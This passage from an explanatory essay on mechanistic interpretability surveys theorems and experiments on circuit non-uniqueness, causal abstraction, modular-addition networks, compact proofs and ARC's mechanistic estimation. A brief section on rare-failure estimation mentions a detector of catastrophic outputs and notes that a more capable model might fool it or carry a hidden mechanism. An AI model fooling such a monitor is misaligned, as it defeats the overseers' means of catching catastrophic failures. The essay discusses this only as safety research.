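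Rao's theorem is consistent with this, because it compares the explanation with the shortest program that produces the same outputs as the model, and that program is short for a table with a pattern. The shortest program for a language model might also be far shorter than the model's weights, and then an exact explanation could be too. If an explanation is simpler than the shortest program, the theorem guarantees at least one error, but it doesn't establish how many there are or whether they matter.

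Rao also proves that, for nearly every large table filled in at random, any explanation less than about a sixth as long as the table is wrong on at least a quarter of the rows. Rao states the theorem for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, which is false. An explanation could list 90 percent of the rows and, for all the rest, give whichever answer is more common among them. It would then be wrong on at most 5 percent of the table.

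Rao concludes from these results that no regulation can at once allow unrestricted AI capabilities, require explanations that people can understand, and require negligible error. The theorem that simpler explanations must err somewhere is too weak to support this for any particular model, since one wrong answer in a trillion might count as negligible. Regulators could also ask for explanations that cover only certain inputs. Rao shows that the best explanation of a given length for a limited range of inputs is at least as accurate on those inputs as the best one for all inputs.

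### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Researchers usually speak of *the* circuit or *the* algorithm behind a behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) tested whether the field's standard criteria pick out a single explanation. They trained a tiny MLP, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, a function of two inputs that is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

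There is more than one way to compute XOR. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1, and outputs 1 if both checks succeed. Another checks for "only A" and "only B", and outputs 1 if either check succeeds. The two algorithms always give the same output but have different intermediate values:

| A | B | At least one | Not both | Only A | Only B | Output |
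|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Méloux and colleagues first found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that was consistent with its activations. They found an average of 536 such interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

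They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. To test each match between an algorithm and a set of neurons, they replaced those values with values from another input and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. This is a demanding form of patching, but 159 matches passed perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

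When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of their networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These numbers may exaggerate the problem for language models. Apart from some random noise, XOR has only four different inputs, which provide little evidence for ruling out explanations. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when they trained a network to compute up to four functions at once, and a language model computes far more than four with the same neurons. But language models still have the problem. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that researchers can arrive at several distinct circuits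 for the same behaviour, depending on how they analyse it.

Having several explanations of a network is not always a problem. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If two explanations of a network made the same predictions for every input and every possible change to the network, a researcher could use either. The choice matters when their predictions differ on something nobody has tested, such as the effect of deleting a neuron that appears in only one of the explanations.

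A single part that looks meaningful can also mislead researchers. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied transformers that predict the next bracket in strings such as "[()]", where every bracket must close in the right order. The textbook method keeps a stack, which is a list of open brackets, and removes the latest one when it closes. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that seemed to do this, because the heads attended to the last unmatched bracket.

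Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer with a simple first layer can solve the task with many other attention patterns, including one that spreads attention evenly over the whole string. Under mild conditions, the transformer only has to satisfy a "balance" condition, which requires an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket to cancel each other's effect on later predictions. The transformers they trained were at least 97 percent accurate but typically had no stack-like attention pattern.

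Wen and colleagues also proved that removing parts of a large enough random transformer can produce a close approximation of any given transformer. A component taken from such a network could therefore look random even though the whole network does something orderly. In the trained models, however, better balance went with better performance, and training that encouraged balance helped the models handle longer strings. Balance was therefore informative, but it is a relation between parts. Wen and colleagues add that their results don't contradict research that studies whole circuits.

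### Matching almost any network to almost any algorithm

The second method that Méloux and colleagues used comes from the theory of causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers the theory as a common language for the field, to help researchers avoid "just-so" stories unconnected to what happens inside the model. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if the network's internal states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

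For example, the text "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for such sentences records in one internal variable whether the giver is the first or second person named, then predicts the other person. If a researcher replaces the variable's value with the value from a sentence in which the first person is the giver, the algorithm's prediction changes from "Juana" to "Kristi". The researcher then makes the corresponding replacement in the network and checks whether the network's prediction changes in the same way. The share of replacements for which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

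To make the replacement, the researcher has to know which part of the network's activations holds the variable. The simplest kind of map assigns the variable to particular neurons. A linear map can also assign it to directions in the activations, like the direction for "a place in France" in the invented model. A non-linear map can rearrange the activations in far more complicated ways, as long as the rearrangement is reversible.

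Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the complexity of the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Every layer has some set of activations that would produce each possible output.
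- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption gives the map most of its power. If a layer still contains all the information about the input, a complicated enough map can treat each input as a separate case and arrange the activations so that every replacement leads to the right output. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an extreme form of overfitting, in which a system memorises its examples instead of learning a general rule.

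They then tried to find such maps in practice, using language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. They trained a non-linear map to match the name-choosing algorithm to models with random weights. The theorem did not apply to these models because they could not do the task, but the match still reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent. The map itself must therefore have learned to choose names, using information that the random layers passed on.

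Two other results make the problem look more manageable. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names absent from its training examples, its accuracy was low. In a different, yes-or-no task, even the non-linear maps they trained reached only about 50 percent accuracy for one algorithm. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers can find it or that it will work for new inputs.

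Linear maps gave more sensible results. In the largest model, they came close to a perfect match only after training, at about the time the model learned the task. But even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task. Using only linear maps also assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always. Researchers who make this assumption may miss the real mechanism, but if they allow any kind of map, they can find almost any mechanism they look for. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

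### Choosing by description length

One remedy is to count the complexity of the map against the explanation. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* develops a general version of this idea from the minimum description length principle, under which the best account of some data takes the fewest bits to write down, including the bits needed to correct its mistakes. In the bank example, the full table takes 16 bits. If the rule about jobs and debts takes 6 bits and its one exception takes 4, the total is 10, so the rule is the better account.

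For neural networks, the paper treats accuracy as a requirement. The researcher chooses how much error to tolerate and then looks for the shortest explanation within that limit. The explanation also has to describe each part of the network well enough to reconstruct what that part does. This rules out describing a part as "a mathematical function", which is true and very short but useless.

The length of an explanation then has two components: the bits needed to describe the parts and how they connect, and the bits needed to relate the parts to concepts that people understand. Splitting one complicated part into ten simple ones may shorten the description of the parts, but it adds connections, and the new parts may be harder to relate to human concepts. By the paper's "parsimony criterion", a simpler description of the network is an improvement only if it saves at least as many bits as it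 adds to the second component.

This would help with the untrained models. The map that matched them to the name-choosing algorithm was itself a neural network, so describing it would make the explanation very long. In a trained model, a much simpler map can do almost as well.

Preferring simpler explanations would not always narrow the choice to one. Both XOR algorithms in the table use three logical operations, so neither is clearly shorter. Méloux and colleagues could not single out one explanation by simplicity in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. But they measured simplicity mainly by circuit size, and a fuller measure might distinguish some of the candidates.

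Measuring how hard a concept is for people to understand is also difficult. The paper suggests a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures that researchers expect to be understandable, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If those expectations are wrong, the shortest explanation may not be the clearest.

No program can compute the length of the shortest description in every case, and finding the smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard. Researchers can use description length to compare explanations they already have, but usually can't use it to show that no better one exists.

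### Choosing by experiment

Better experiments can also rule out explanations. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers often move too quickly from an observation to a claim about a mechanism. They ask researchers to consider first how far a result depends on the way they measured it, and then to work through five further questions:

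1. Are neurons, features, circuits or some larger pattern the right things to study for this behaviour?
2. Does the network use the information that the researchers found, or does it only contain it?
3. What operation does a component perform, beyond having some effect on the output?
4. How do the components depend on one another?
5. What stays the same under other conditions, or in networks trained from different random weights?

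An experiment on mice shows how researchers can answer the fourth question. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, activity in both halves of its brain predicts the movement. Each half might maintain the plan alone, the two might hold spare copies, or they might depend on each other. When neuroscientists briefly silenced one half, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both, activity did not recover before the wait ended. Together, the results suggest that either half can hold the plan and restore it in the other, which neither result would have shown alone.

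Hu and colleagues don't prove that following their principles will leave only one explanation. Many of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues found had already passed a perfect intervention test, so repeating that test would not separate them. The fifth question may be more useful, because rival explanations may differ in their details but share something more general. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which language models kept roughly the same algorithm during training and across model sizes, although the components that carried it out changed. Similarly, SAEs trained separately on the same model can find different features that occupy much the same regions of its activations.

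## Small networks that have been explained completely, or nearly

One of the best-known networks that researchers describe as fully reverse-engineered has about 227,000 parameters and only adds two numbers. The research organisation ARC applies a stricter standard, and the largest trained network it believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The difference in size is partly due to differences between the networks and partly due to what each group accepts as an explanation.

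### Adding by rotation

Modular addition works like a clock, where 10 o'clock plus 3 hours is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add this way with 113 numbers instead of 12. They showed the network 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

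The network turns each number into an angle and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 becomes 300 degrees, or (0.5, −0.87), and 3 becomes 90 degrees, or (0, 1). The network combines them with the school formulas for the sum of two angles:

- cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87
- sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

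The point (0.87, 0.5) lies at 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock. Finally, the network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and this point. The answer 1 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 get 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1.

The right answer leads by only 0.13, and with 113 numbers on the circle the lead would be less than 0.002. The network therefore does the calculation on five circles at once, with a different step between successive numbers on each. If the clock had a second circle on which successive hours were 150 degrees apart, the neighbours 12 and 2 would score −0.87 on it, which would bring their totals to 0. The right answer would have a total of 2, and the next-highest totals would be 1, for 11 and 3.

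Nanda and colleagues found these cosines and sines throughout the network. Formulas of this kind accounted for 95 percent of the variation in its output scores. For 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, a simple formula based on one circle accounted for more than 85 percent of the variation in the neuron's activation. Replacing those activations with the formulas' values raised the loss by only 3 percent. Removing everything except the five circles from the output scores lowered the loss by 70 percent, while removing the directions in the MLP's activations that carry the five circles made the network do worse than random guessing.

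### What the first explanation left out

The formulas for adding angles require multiplication, which a single MLP neuron cannot do. It only adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU. Attention heads can multiply, because they scale the information they move by an amount that depends on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on 59 numbers but fixed the attention so that it always gave both inputs equal weight and could not multiply them. These networks still learned to add, by a method that Zhong and colleagues named "pizza" to distinguish it from the "clock" method above.

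The pizza method averages the two points. For 10 and 3, the average of (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1) is (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 15 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, so the answer is again 1. But if the two numbers are opposite each other, their average is the centre of the circle, which has no angle. For example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers, but both pairs of points average to the centre.

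This weakness helped Zhong and colleagues identify the method. When they left only one circle in the network, its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, and the errors depended on how far apart the two inputs were. The pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in the remaining output scores, compared with about 75 percent for the clock formula.

Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every possible input and established that it doubles the angle, but this does not explain how it does so. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes the mechanism. Each neuron has a preferred angle. It is active when the average of the two inputs lies within 90 degrees of that angle, and it raises the scores of answers near twice that angle. The preferred angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so the neurons' total effect is highest at twice the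 angle of the average.

With infinitely many neurons, the total would be an integral. If s is the angle of the average, t is the angle of a candidate answer and φ is a neuron's preferred angle, then

∫ ReLU[cos(s − φ)] × cos(t − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(t − 2s),

where φ goes once around the circle. The right-hand side is largest when t equals 2s, which is the correct answer. Students learn to approximate an integral by adding up the areas of thin rectangles under a curve, and in the network each neuron supplies one rectangle. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, this approximation was off by only 3 to 5 percent.

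Yip and colleagues also corrected the pizza account. The complete network's output scores fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula. They traced this to a weaker signal in the same neurons, on extra circles where the step between numbers is twice as large. Two numbers that are opposite each other on an original circle coincide on the matching extra circle, so the weaker signal helps where the stronger one fails. Zhong and colleagues had noticed these extra circles but thought they didn't contribute significantly to the final predictions.

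Researchers can also miss an explanation by describing a network in the wrong terms. Networks that learn modular multiplication seemed to use every possible circle at once, which suggested an algorithm that was harder to understand. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this impression to the use of a mathematical tool suited to addition. With the corresponding tool for multiplication, the networks turn out to use only a few circles, because they convert multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. The numbers 2 and 6 are second and third in this list, and adding their positions gives the fifth entry, 5, which is the remainder when 2 × 6 is divided by 7.

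### Proofs as a measure of understanding

Someone who understands why a network works should be able to prove that it works without trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this idea into a measure of understanding. They prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy with computer assistance, then count the arithmetic operations the proof takes and compare the bound with the true accuracy. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, a tighter bound or both. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this measure can be used to grade any causal explanation, whatever method produced it.

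Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had about 8,300 parameters, a single attention head and no MLP. The head attends far more strongly to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so a number gets nearly 500 times as much attention as one that is 5 smaller. The table shows three of the 102 kinds of proof the researchers tried, with averages over the 151 networks.

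| What the proof relies on | Operations | Accuracy it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The separate roles of attending and copying, so that it only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also the way attention increases with the size of a number | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and guarantees an accuracy less than five percentage points lower. Several proofs that replaced more of the network with a simple pattern guaranteed only about 30 percent accuracy, and some guaranteed almost none.

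The obstacle was the small errors left over by the explanation. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several tables of weights. Gross and colleagues could replace each table with its main pattern, leaving a small remainder, but they could not explain how the remainders combine, so a proof had to allow for the worst possible combination. For example, 100 errors of 0.01 with random signs usually add up to about 0.1 or less, but if the signs are unknown, a proof must allow for a total of 1. In the trained networks, the worst-case figure was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up from one layer to the next. If so, the problem will be worse in deeper networks.

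Yip and colleagues had the same problem. The error in their rectangle approximation was 3 to 5 percent, but without running the network on every input, they could only prove an upper bound of 48 to 70 percent, depending on the circle. They attribute the gap to not fully understanding how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel out.

Proofs have also helped with a disagreement that other tests left open, about how networks learn to combine rearrangements. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one after another always has the same effect as a single rearrangement. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that networks trained on this task represent each rearrangement as a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiply the matrices. Modular addition by rotation is a special case of this method. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023)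 used the same set-up but found no matrix multiplication. It concluded that the network works with sets of rearrangements, such as all those that put the second object in fourth place, and counts how many sets contain both the true result and a candidate answer.

Evidence supported both explanations. Chughtai and colleagues could account for 84.8 percent of the variation in one network's output scores, and ablating the rest did not change the loss. But *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that each explanation described real properties of individual neurons without showing how the neurons work together. In its account, a group of neurons shares a small set of arrows, such as five evenly spaced arrows in four dimensions, and each rearrangement of the objects also rearranges the arrows. The group contains a neuron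 for every pair of arrows.

Wu and colleagues then trained 100 networks and tried to prove minimum levels of accuracy for them. Proofs based on the sets of rearrangements could not guarantee more than 0 percent for any network. With the new explanation, they proved an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time that checking every input takes. The new proofs also guaranteed only 0 percent for about half of the networks, and on inspection many of these did not fit the explanation. Earlier researchers had used interventions to test the account based on sets, but these interventions gave similar results in a network for which that account could not be true.

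A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the fault may lie in how someone translated the informal explanation into a proof. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions when they translated the rival account.

### Estimates and surprise

ARC funded the work on compact proofs but thinks proofs are too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares the problem to the digits of π. Everyone expects a tenth of them to be zeros, because there is no known reason for any digit to be more common than another, but nobody has proved it. Proving that something has no hidden pattern is hard, and a proof about a network may have to do this for every leftover error.

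ARC wants mechanistic estimates instead of proofs. A mechanistic estimate is a prediction of a network's average behaviour, deduced from its weights rather than extrapolated from sample runs. It takes account of every pattern that anyone has pointed out and treats everything else as random. For the network that picks the largest of four numbers, such an estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. But an estimate can be wrong if the network contains a pattern that nobody has noticed, so it offers less assurance than a proof, particularly against a deliberately hidden mechanism.

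ARC judges whether an estimate amounts to a full explanation by counting the remaining surprise in bits. Correctly calling one coin toss counts as one bit, and calling ten in a row counts as ten. The total includes both the coincidences that the explanation relies on and whatever is still surprising once the explanation is known.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs. With no explanation, this is as surprising as correctly predicting 256 coin flips, which amounts to 256 bits of surprise. The last gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Pointing this out takes one bit and leaves about 106 bits of surprise, for a total of 107. A gate-by-gate comparison shows that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other half, so one of them is always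 true and no surprise remains. This explanation takes 23 bits in total, 22 for the comparison and one for pointing out the OR gate. ARC built the circuit by choosing one half at random and adding its opposite, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

ARC considers a trained network fully understood if the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that training applied in selecting its weights.

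### AlgZoo

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* challenged other researchers to meet this standard with a collection of networks that have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has mostly studied the ones that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, which read the list one number at a time and update a small set of neurons after each:

- h<sub>0</sub> = 0
- h<sub>t+1</sub> = ReLU(W<sup>hh</sup>h<sub>t</sub> + W<sup>hi</sup>x<sub>t</sub>)
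- scores = W<sup>oh</sup>h<sub>n</sub>

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the number the network is reading, h<sub>t</sub> holds the neurons' activations before the network reads that number, and n is the length of the list. The three Ws are tables of weights. The network's answer is the position with the highest score.

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has two neurons and reads two numbers, so the second-largest number is the smaller one. ARC also built a perfect version by hand, whose two neurons have activations p and q. When this version reads a number x, it replaces p with ReLU(−p + q + x) and q with ReLU(p − q − x). At the end, the score for the first position is p − q and the score for the second is q − p.

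| Input | p, q after the first number | p, q after the second number | Scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −1 | First position |
| (2, 1) | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, 1 | Second position |

A complete explanation of the hand-built network is that, for any two numbers, p is the second minus the first and q is the first minus the second, with any negative result replaced by zero.

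The trained version has 10 parameters and makes a mistake on about one input in 13,000. ARC found that its possible inputs fall into six regions. In each region, the difference between the two scores is one positive number times the first input minus another positive number times the second. In four of the regions, it is enough to know which of the two multipliers is larger. In the other two, the multipliers have to be almost equal for the network to be accurate, and they are, to within about one part in 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048. The tiny mismatch accounts for the network's mistakes. ARC counted the surprise as follows:

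| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| Whether each of the 10 weights is positive or negative | 10 |
| Whether each of the 4 weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1, ignoring its sign | 4 |
| Which multiplier is larger in each of 4 regions | 4 |
| That the multipliers almost match in 2 regions, at 11 bits each | 22 |
| **Total** | **40** |

ARC thinks training plausibly had to supply about that many bits, mostly to make the multipliers match, so it considers the network fully understood. The estimate took only a handful of calculations, whereas measuring the error rate as precisely would have taken tens of thousands of sample runs.

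Checking every region does not work for larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The next network has four neurons and 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input, and is 98.5 percent accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries in the network's weights to avoid checking every region, and produced estimates about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than it is about the smaller one.

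The network that ARC has failed to explain has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input, and is 95.3 percent accurate. ARC understands some of its neurons. One approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number raises that maximum. After 3, 5 and 9, they would hold about 5 and 4. A third stores how far the latest number falls below the largest so far, and two more use the largest number so far with one earlier number left out. Leaving a number out is useful because leaving out the largest number in a list reveals the second-largest. ARC extended the idea into a hand-built network that is 99 percent accurate but needs 22 neurons.

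The other 11 neurons of the trained network have denser connections, and ARC could not match most of them to neurons in the hand-built version. The approximations also became less accurate for more complicated neurons. Above all, ARC could not use its understanding of the network to estimate the network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. It invited other researchers to try.

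One reader described the activations of four neurons with a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another, Martin Keane, found that the network became 100 percent accurate when he set every input except the largest two to zero. Almost every ablation badly hurt the network's accuracy, so it seems to have no redundant parts. ARC replied that he seemed to be getting close, but asked whether he could use his account to estimate the accuracy, which would mean deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them in the network's behaviour. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step. This reduces the network to simple linear operations, but with a different one for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy. The analysis also leaves out the eight smaller numbers, which, judging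 by his experiment, cause all of the network's mistakes. ARC's challenge appears to still be open.

### From tiny networks to large ones

ARC observes that language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, and concludes that fully understanding these networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. If current methods cannot fully explain a network with 432 parameters, there is little reason to expect them to fully explain one with a trillion.

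The failure is weaker evidence against more modest aims. ARC understood the 432-parameter network well enough to design a more accurate one, which is substantial understanding by most standards. Sampling is also hard to beat, since running that network on 10,000 random lists would usually give its accuracy to within a few tenths of a percentage point. However, sampling is almost useless for estimating the rate of failures so rare that the sample probably contains none, and these are the failures for which ARC most wants estimates. The strict standard therefore matters most when the goal is assurance against rare failures.

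The number of parameters in a network is also a poor guide to how hard it is to explain. The modular-addition network has about 500 times as many parameters as the 16-neuron network that ARC could not fully explain, but it repeats a few regular patterns across hundreds of neurons. The 16-neuron network may be hard to explain partly because it is so small. ARC's tidy solution needs 22 neurons, so training had to find a more compressed one. A larger network might have room for a tidier method, but it would also have many more methods to explain.

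ARC has had more success with some much larger, untrained networks. For MLPs with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that in some cases match the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation. These networks have around 200,000 weights or more, so size alone is not the obstacle. Training adds structure that an estimate has to take into account, and ARC is still working on extending the method to trained networks.

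The successes on small networks may not carry over to large ones. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a great deal of manual work on a network with a single circuit for a simple task, while larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks. Researchers also already knew the mathematics of modular addition. Even a small network may not learn the rule behind its training data. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, researchers who did not know the rule that generated a small transformer's training labels worked out how the transformer labelled its inputs. They could not recover the rule, and argued that the network had never learned it.

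An explanation of how the MLP in a modular-addition network works came nearly two years after the first account of the network. During that time, anyone with an ordinary computer could check a claim about the network against every possible input, which nobody can do for a language model.

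## Explanations meant for an algorithm and not for a person

ARC expects large networks to be too complex for anyone to understand fully, but it still wants full explanations of them. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes writing these explanations in a formal language for an algorithm to use. An explanation could be as large and unreadable as the network itself. It would be good enough if the algorithm could use it to predict the network's average behaviour at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would with the same amount of computation. The compression argument doesn't apply to these explanations, because nobody has to read them.

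ARC wants such predictions mainly for the rare failures that sampling misses. It imagines a detector, perhaps a team of AI systems, that labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. Developers would look for the kinds of input most likely to set off the detector, then retrain the model to behave better on them. Both steps require an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. (A model more capable than the detector might also fool it, a problem that ARC hopes to solve by other means.)

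### Three one-in-a-million events

In ARC's example, the detector reports a catastrophe only if an output meets three conditions. Each is met one time in a million, independently of the others, so the probability of all three is 10<sup>−18</sup>. Someone who looked for a catastrophe only by running the model would need about 10<sup>18</sup> runs to see one, which would take about 32,000 years at a million runs per second.

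Someone who knew how the detector worked could estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them. A million runs for each event, or three million in total, would take about three seconds but give only rough estimates, because each event would occur about once. A hundred million runs for each event would be enough to estimate each probability to within about 10 percent. The total would then be 300 million runs, which is still billions of times fewer than 10<sup>18</sup>.

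The reduction in runs depends entirely on knowing that the events are independent. If something in the model linked them and raised the true probability to 10<sup>−12</sup>, the estimate would be a million times too low, and a few million runs would not reveal the mistake. The explanation therefore has to show from the weights how the events are related.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC has turned this hope into a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. It concerns a network M with weights θ, whose input has two parts, c and x. An estimator G receives the weights, an explanation π, the context c and a number ε that sets the required accuracy. ARC conjectures that every network architecture has an estimator, and every choice of weights an explanation, such that for every ε

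E<sub>c</sub>[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E<sub>x</sub>[M<sub>θ</sub>(c, x)])<sup>2</sup>] ≤ ε<sup>2</sup> E<sub>c</sub>[Var<sub>x</sub>[M<sub>θ</sub>(c, x)]].

Here E is the average over random values of c or x, and Var<sub>x</sub> measures how much the output varies with x. The left side is the estimator's average squared error. The right side is the squared error expected from running the network on 1/ε<sup>2</sup> random inputs. If ε is 0.01, that means 10,000 runs. For an output that is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is 0.25, so the typical error may be at most 0.005.

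ARC adds three conditions:

- **Time.** The estimator may take no longer than a fixed multiple of the time needed for 1/ε<sup>2</sup> runs of the network.
- **Length.** The explanation may be no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of the weights. ARC thinks that is enough room, because an object with far more structure than its own size would be an "outrageous coincidence".
- **Method.** The estimator must be mechanistic, so it may not extrapolate from sample runs.

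The last condition rules out extrapolating from samples. Suppose that a network has about a million possible inputs, that the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and that the estimator tries 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would give an estimate close to 1. A mechanistic estimator corrects the average for only those 100 inputs and returns 0.0001, because nothing in the explanation implies that the other inputs are similar. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the estimator may return 1 only once it has that explanation.

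ARC introduced the context c to close a loophole in an earlier version of the principle. In that version, the network had only the input x, so the explanation could simply state the correct average for the estimator to copy. In the final version, the explanation has to work for a context drawn at random. A context of 100 bits has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible values, far too many for the explanation to list an answer for each, so it has to describe something about the network that helps with most of them. ARC asks for accuracy only on average over contexts, because a single context could contain an entire program that no explanation of the weights would cover. Even if the principle is true, it does not guarantee an accurate estimate for every context.

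ARC believes the principle because it thinks a pattern too strong to be chance must have a cause, which an explanation can identify. Take the condition "(A and B) and (B and C)", where A, B and C are each true half the time. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so treating the brackets as independent gives 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, and the explanation only has to include the fact that B appears twice. Some facts have no cause of this kind. A network might ignore all but 10 of its input bits and respond to those 10 arbitrarily. The explanation can then list the bits that matter, and the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only 512 of them, it will do only slightly better than random sampling, so in general ARC only asks the estimator to match random sampling. ARC hopes for much better results on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

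*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) points out that this bold conjecture implies someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play any games.

### Cumulant propagation

Wu and colleagues at ARC tested the idea on MLPs with random weights. Their method, cumulant propagation, starts with a statistical description of all the inputs and uses the weights to work out a similar description of each layer's activations in turn, without running the network on any input. The descriptions consist of cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages. Second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, which measure how much each neuron varies and how much two neurons vary together. Third- and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve, such as lopsidedness.

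A network with three neurons is enough to show the steps. Its inputs x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are independent random numbers that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer computes A = ReLU(x<sub>1</sub>) and B = ReLU(0.6x<sub>1</sub> + 0.8x<sub>2</sub>), and the output is ReLU(A − B). The method estimates the average output as follows:

1. Before the first ReLU, both totals have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. These values are exact.
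2. After ReLU, A and B each have a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. Their covariance falls to about 0.15, by an approximation that works best when neurons are only weakly related.
3. The difference A − B therefore has mean 0 and a variance of 0.34 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.38.
4. If A − B followed a bell curve with that variance, the average after the last ReLU would be 0.25.

The true average is 0.18. Leaving out the covariance would have given 0.33, so the second-order description helps, but its estimate is still far off. Most of the remaining error arises because A − B does not follow a bell curve. It is exactly zero about 35 percent of the time, whenever both totals are negative. Third- and higher-order cumulants can capture some of this departure from a bell curve.

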